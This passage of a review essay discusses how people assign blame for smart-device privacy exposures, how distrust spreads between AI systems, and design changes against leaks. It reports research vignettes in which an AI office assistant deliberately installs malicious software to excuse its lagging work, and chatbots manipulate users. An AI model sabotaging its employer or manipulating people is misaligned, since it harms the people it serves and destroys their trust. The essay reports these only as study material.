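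That story told participants exactly what the developer had done wrong. A family whose speaker swears at a child knows what the speaker did but nothing about how its maker tested it. This seems the more likely way for a company to escape blame in cases of exposure, because people can't see the company's part in the event. Blame also depends on the details of the case. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), which concerns manipulative behaviour by chatbots, 22 participants held the company responsible in one scenario and 8 held the language model responsible. In another scenario, where the model's reasoning was opaque, 13 named the model and 11 named the company.

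Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, tested how people reassign blame when they can no longer blame the AI. Their 199 American participants acted as jurors and divided 100 points of fault among the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. Each judged two of four cases. In the case involving a leaked manuscript, about 40% of the answers gave the AI some fault. The researchers then told participants that an AI cannot legally bear fault and had them divide the points again.

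Three participants began with the same division in the manuscript case and ended with very different ones:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| First participant, without the AI | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| Second participant, without the AI | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| Third participant, without the AI | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

The first moved all the AI's points to the company. The second divided them roughly in proportion to the fault each party already had. The third gave so many to the victim and user that the company ended with fewer than it had at the start.

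Across the four cases, the victim or user gained points at the company's expense in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI. Much of this was proportional sharing, as with the second participant. After Nguyen and colleagues allowed for that, the victim or user still gained more than a proportional share in 26 of 95 answers (27%). The AI did shield the company, but only in a minority of answers and mostly at the expense of the people around it. Victims of exposure may be especially vulnerable to this, because the person whose photographs appear on the family tablet often set up the account.

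These jurors did not need to see much of a mind in AI to find it at fault. The fault they assigned was at most weakly correlated with how much mind they saw in the AI systems they used themselves (about 0.12 for planning and self-control and 0.11 for pain and pleasure, neither clearly different from zero). The link might have been stronger if they had rated the AI in the case itself. One juror gave the AI 20 points for the manuscript leak because it "should not be regurgitating confidential information", but gave it no more than that because the company was responsible for teaching it not to.

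## What the accounts imply for privacy, trust and AI ethics

Shank and Gott found that exposures were the most common wrongs in the accounts, perhaps because they happen often on personal and home devices. They therefore argue that research on AI ethics should "not only focus on" dramatic dilemmas, such as a driverless car choosing whom to sacrifice, but also cover everyday interactions with technology.

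### From common complaints to a research agenda

The starting point holds as a description of what respondents wrote, since up to 51% of the accounts concerned an exposure. But it doesn't show how important exposures are compared with driverless-car dilemmas. Few people in 2020 had ridden in a driverless car, and even a regular passenger would be unlikely ever to see one in a situation where it had to hit one person or another. A survey of firsthand accounts would therefore mostly miss such dilemmas, even if they were important.

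Shares of accounts can't show how often exposures happen, but tests of the devices help a little. Dubois, Kolcun and Mandalari (2020) twice played 134 hours of television near popular smart speakers in the US and the UK. In the worst cases, the speakers switched on by mistake 0.95 times an hour. On some devices, a tenth of these false activations lasted at least ten seconds, long enough to catch a couple of sentences.

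*Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (2020) describes a program that searched a pronouncing dictionary for words and short phrases that sound like a smart speaker's wake word, then played them in a synthetic voice. It found false triggers for every smart speaker tested, so the problem is not confined to one manufacturer. However, because the phrases were chosen to fool the speakers, the results are weak evidence of how often ordinary conversation triggers them.

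A false activation leads to an exposure only if other mistakes follow, as several did in Portland. Exposures could be very rare in any one home and still be frequent across a country. Suppose a household has the television on for four hours a day and its speaker misfires at the worst rate, about 1,390 times a year. If one in 10,000 of those false activations sent a recording to somebody (an invented figure), the household would have one exposure in about seven years. A million households like it would have nearly 140,000 a year.

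Common events are not necessarily the most serious. A thousand overheard dental appointments probably matter less than one death on the road. But everyday devices can also do serious harm. In *A Haunted (Smart) House* (Holmstrand, 2022), survivors of abuse through smart home devices describe locks that change when nobody is home and music that blares while people try to sleep. These cases differ from an AI's accidental leak because a human abuser is using the device, but they show how much power an ordinary home device can have over a person's life.

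Shank and Gott's conclusion holds despite these doubts because it is modest. They ask researchers to look beyond the dilemmas, not to drop them. Their 2020 percentages could not support the much stronger claim made by Johannes Himmelreich, then an ethics fellow at Stanford University, who calls extreme situations "a distraction" in an article on self-driving cars. He argues that the hard questions come from ordinary traffic, such as how cars should behave at crosswalks, because the answers affect a whole city.

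Even the modest conclusion assumes that researchers had been neglecting everyday technology. This seems right for cars, since Basl and Behrends write in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* that accident scenarios had dominated public and academic discussion. It is less true of smart speakers, which computer security researchers were already testing by 2020. The neglect was probably greater in moral psychology, where researchers often relied on invented dilemmas.

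### What people do after a worrying incident

*Discontinuance and Restricted Acceptance to Reduce Worry after Unwanted Incidents* (Shank, Wright and colleagues, 2022) describes interviews with ten people about worrying incidents with smart home devices. The two main reactions were to stop using the device or to keep it but restrict its use. Three of the ten had more mixed reactions, between accepting the technology and rejecting it. *Rejecting and Restricting Smart Home Technology* (Wright and Shank, 2022) covers the same ten interviews, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

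The interviewers asked each person what technology they used, what had happened and what led them to act. Some worries began with an incident, while others grew over time. The worries were about the products themselves rather than how well they performed, so a person could object to having a speaker in the bedroom even if it played music very well.

The researchers had heard such stories before the published interviews, though possibly from different people. Missouri S&T's *Researchers seek participants for study of why people reject smart devices* (2019) quotes Wright on "the Roomba that attacks the cat". According to Missouri S&T's *A look at the dark side of smart tech* (2019), Shank had collected stories of home devices that shared private medical data with others in the household.

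People also turn devices off for more ordinary reasons. Shank and Wright had filled the university's solar houses with smart devices and surveyed the students who lived there. The students largely ignored the devices or switched them off because learning to use them didn't seem worth the time. Some did complain about privacy, for instance about why a motion detector needed to detect their presence. So unplugging a speaker doesn't prove that someone has had an incident with it, or even that they distrust it.

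Ten interviews can show that a reaction exists but not how common it is. If one in ten people who have a worrying incident complained to the manufacturer, ten randomly chosen interviewees would have about a 35% chance (0.9^10) of including no one who had complained. If four of the ten had stopped using the device, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%.

These ten were not a random sample, since someone who laughed off an incident had no worry to report. The 2019 appeal also asked for people near Rolla, Missouri, who had bought smart home devices and stopped using them. If some of the ten responded to that appeal, that partly explains why quitting was common among them.

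Population figures suggest that worry does not usually stop people from using smart home devices. A British survey of 2,101 people found that they were not convinced their privacy and security would be safe with these devices, Engineers Ireland reports. Yet in Canada, use rose from 42% in 2020 to 47% in 2022, according to figures cited in Percy-Campbell's *User Perception of Smart Home Surveillance*. Use can rise even while a steady number of people quit, as long as more people start.

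### Whether distrust spreads to other AIs

A bad experience with one AI may also change how people see AIs that had nothing to do with it. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) call this moral spillover and test it in two online experiments with American participants.

In the first study, 720 people read about an office assistant that was either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind, and the damage disrupted its co-workers' jobs. In the other, it downloaded ordinary software by the standard procedure. Participants then rated the assistant and its group (chatbot assistants or human assistants in general) from 1 to 7 on how likely each was to act immorally, how likely it was to act morally, and how much moral concern it deserved.

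The second experiment, with 684 people, used the same story but named the assistant Ezal, which sounded neither clearly human nor clearly artificial. The groups were now AIs in general and humans in general, and every participant rated both. The averages below are for the group that Ezal or the unnamed assistant belonged to.

| Group | Expected immorality after neutral act | Expected immorality after immoral act | Change in moral concern |
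|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 | −0.37 |
| Human assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 | −0.36 |
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 | −0.63 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 | −0.25 (not significant) |

One assistant's sabotage made people think worse of chatbot assistants, human assistants and AIs in general, but not significantly worse of humans in general. Manoli and colleagues measured the size of these effects with partial eta squared, the share of variation in the ratings that a factor explains after setting aside what the other factors explain. In the first experiment, the assistant's behaviour explained 13% of the variation in how immoral people expected the group to be, 6% in how moral they expected it to be, and 2% in moral concern. None of these effects differed significantly between chatbots and humans, although the difference for expected immorality was close to significant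 (p = 0.07).

In the second experiment, the corresponding figures were 6%, 1% and 3% for AIs and humans together. The extra spillover among AIs explained a further 4% for each of the first two ratings and about 1% for moral concern. These effects are fairly small, but they came from one short story about an assistant that participants had never met.

"Double standard" is a slightly misleading name for this result. Even after reading about Ezal's sabotage, people expected less immorality from AIs in general (3.61) than from humans after a neutral story (4.05). Their opinion of AIs changed more than their opinion of humans, but it had been better to begin with. Most people already know that some humans sabotage their employers, so they learn little from one more example.

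Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as much alike and humans as varied, but they did not test this explanation. They also changed three things between the experiments, so it is unclear which one stopped the spillover among humans. Six studies that Schulman, Bigman and Ferguson describe in EASP's conference programme, *Social Psychology in the Age of AI* (2026), give the explanation some support. Participants expected an AI's performance to vary less than a human's and changed their minds about the AI faster. The difference disappeared when the researchers gave participants equal information about how much each varied. These studies concern opinions of one AI rather than AIs as a group, but the reasoning is similar.

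The effect also extends to unintentional errors, which resemble most exposures more than sabotage does. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in four experiments that people generalised more from an AI's error to other AIs than from a human's error to other humans. They attribute this to people's belief that AI is inflexible and can't learn from its errors.

The public still distinguishes between AIs. Ladak and colleagues found that people rate a Tesla and a Roomba very differently on moral agency. But a scandal involving either one could lower both ratings.

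Exposures may reduce trust in AI generally, but this is less certain. Manoli and colleagues measured moral opinions immediately after a story, and did not measure trust or what people did weeks later. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) cites an experiment that came closer to measuring behaviour, in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated algorithms. A similar experiment with a leaked message would be more informative than another with sabotage, because people blame an AI less when they think it acted unintentionally.

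Some spillover is reasonable. Two smart speakers of the same model run the same software, so a leak by one is good evidence about the other, whereas one secretary's dishonesty is poor evidence about the next secretary. Spillover becomes unfair when the other systems don't share the fault. OECD's *Grok AI Chatbot Exposes Sensitive Personal Data of Individuals* (2025) records Grok's disclosures as an actual harm, but other chatbots had declined similar requests, so it would be wrong to conclude from Grok that every chatbot gives out addresses.

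### Design changes that could prevent exposure

Manoli and colleagues recommend that designers explain how AI systems differ, build in apologies and be open about imperfections. This might stop distrust from spreading, but an apology cannot undo an exposure once a colleague has read the message. The 2020 accounts describe how exposures happened, and these details suggest changes that might prevent them. The suggestions below are inferences from those accounts, and no one has tested them on these incidents.

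When an account shares content across devices, its owner needs to control which types of content appear on each one. When someone adds the family tablet to an account, the software could ask whether other people use it and, if so, leave out messages, photographs and browsing history while still showing the calendar. This would be somewhat less convenient, since automatic copying is much of the reason for having one account. But it would also keep private content from relatives who use the tablet, which protection against hackers does not do.

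Messages are harder to keep private on audio devices. A speaker that recognises voices could read messages aloud only when their owner asks, but it would not detect the owner's manager sitting silently at the table. Detecting silent people takes a camera or a motion sensor, so protecting the owner's messages would mean collecting more information about everyone in the room. A simpler solution is to have the speaker announce only that a message has arrived and leave the text on the owner's phone.

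Requiring a tap on the phone could also help prevent accidental sending, because a tap would be much harder to give by accident than the spoken confirmation that the Echo misheard in Portland. A short delay would let the owner cancel. Some manufacturers already check the wake word a second time, but they do this on their own servers, after the sound has left the house.

For children, the safest default is to have content filters on until an adult turns them off. Adults who live alone would find this irritating, but they would only have to change the setting once. Asking about children during set-up is not enough, because a household without children may still have young visitors. In toys that compose their own replies, the filters must also keep working throughout a long conversation, which the filters in PIRG's tests did not.

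More sharing settings could lead people to blame owners for leaks. Meyers and colleagues report in the EASP programme that people blame humans more for an AI's mistakes when a manual mode exists. After a leak, a manufacturer could similarly point to a setting that the owner never found. This is a reason to make the private setting the default, which also protects guests and people who send messages, since they can't change the settings on someone else's speaker.
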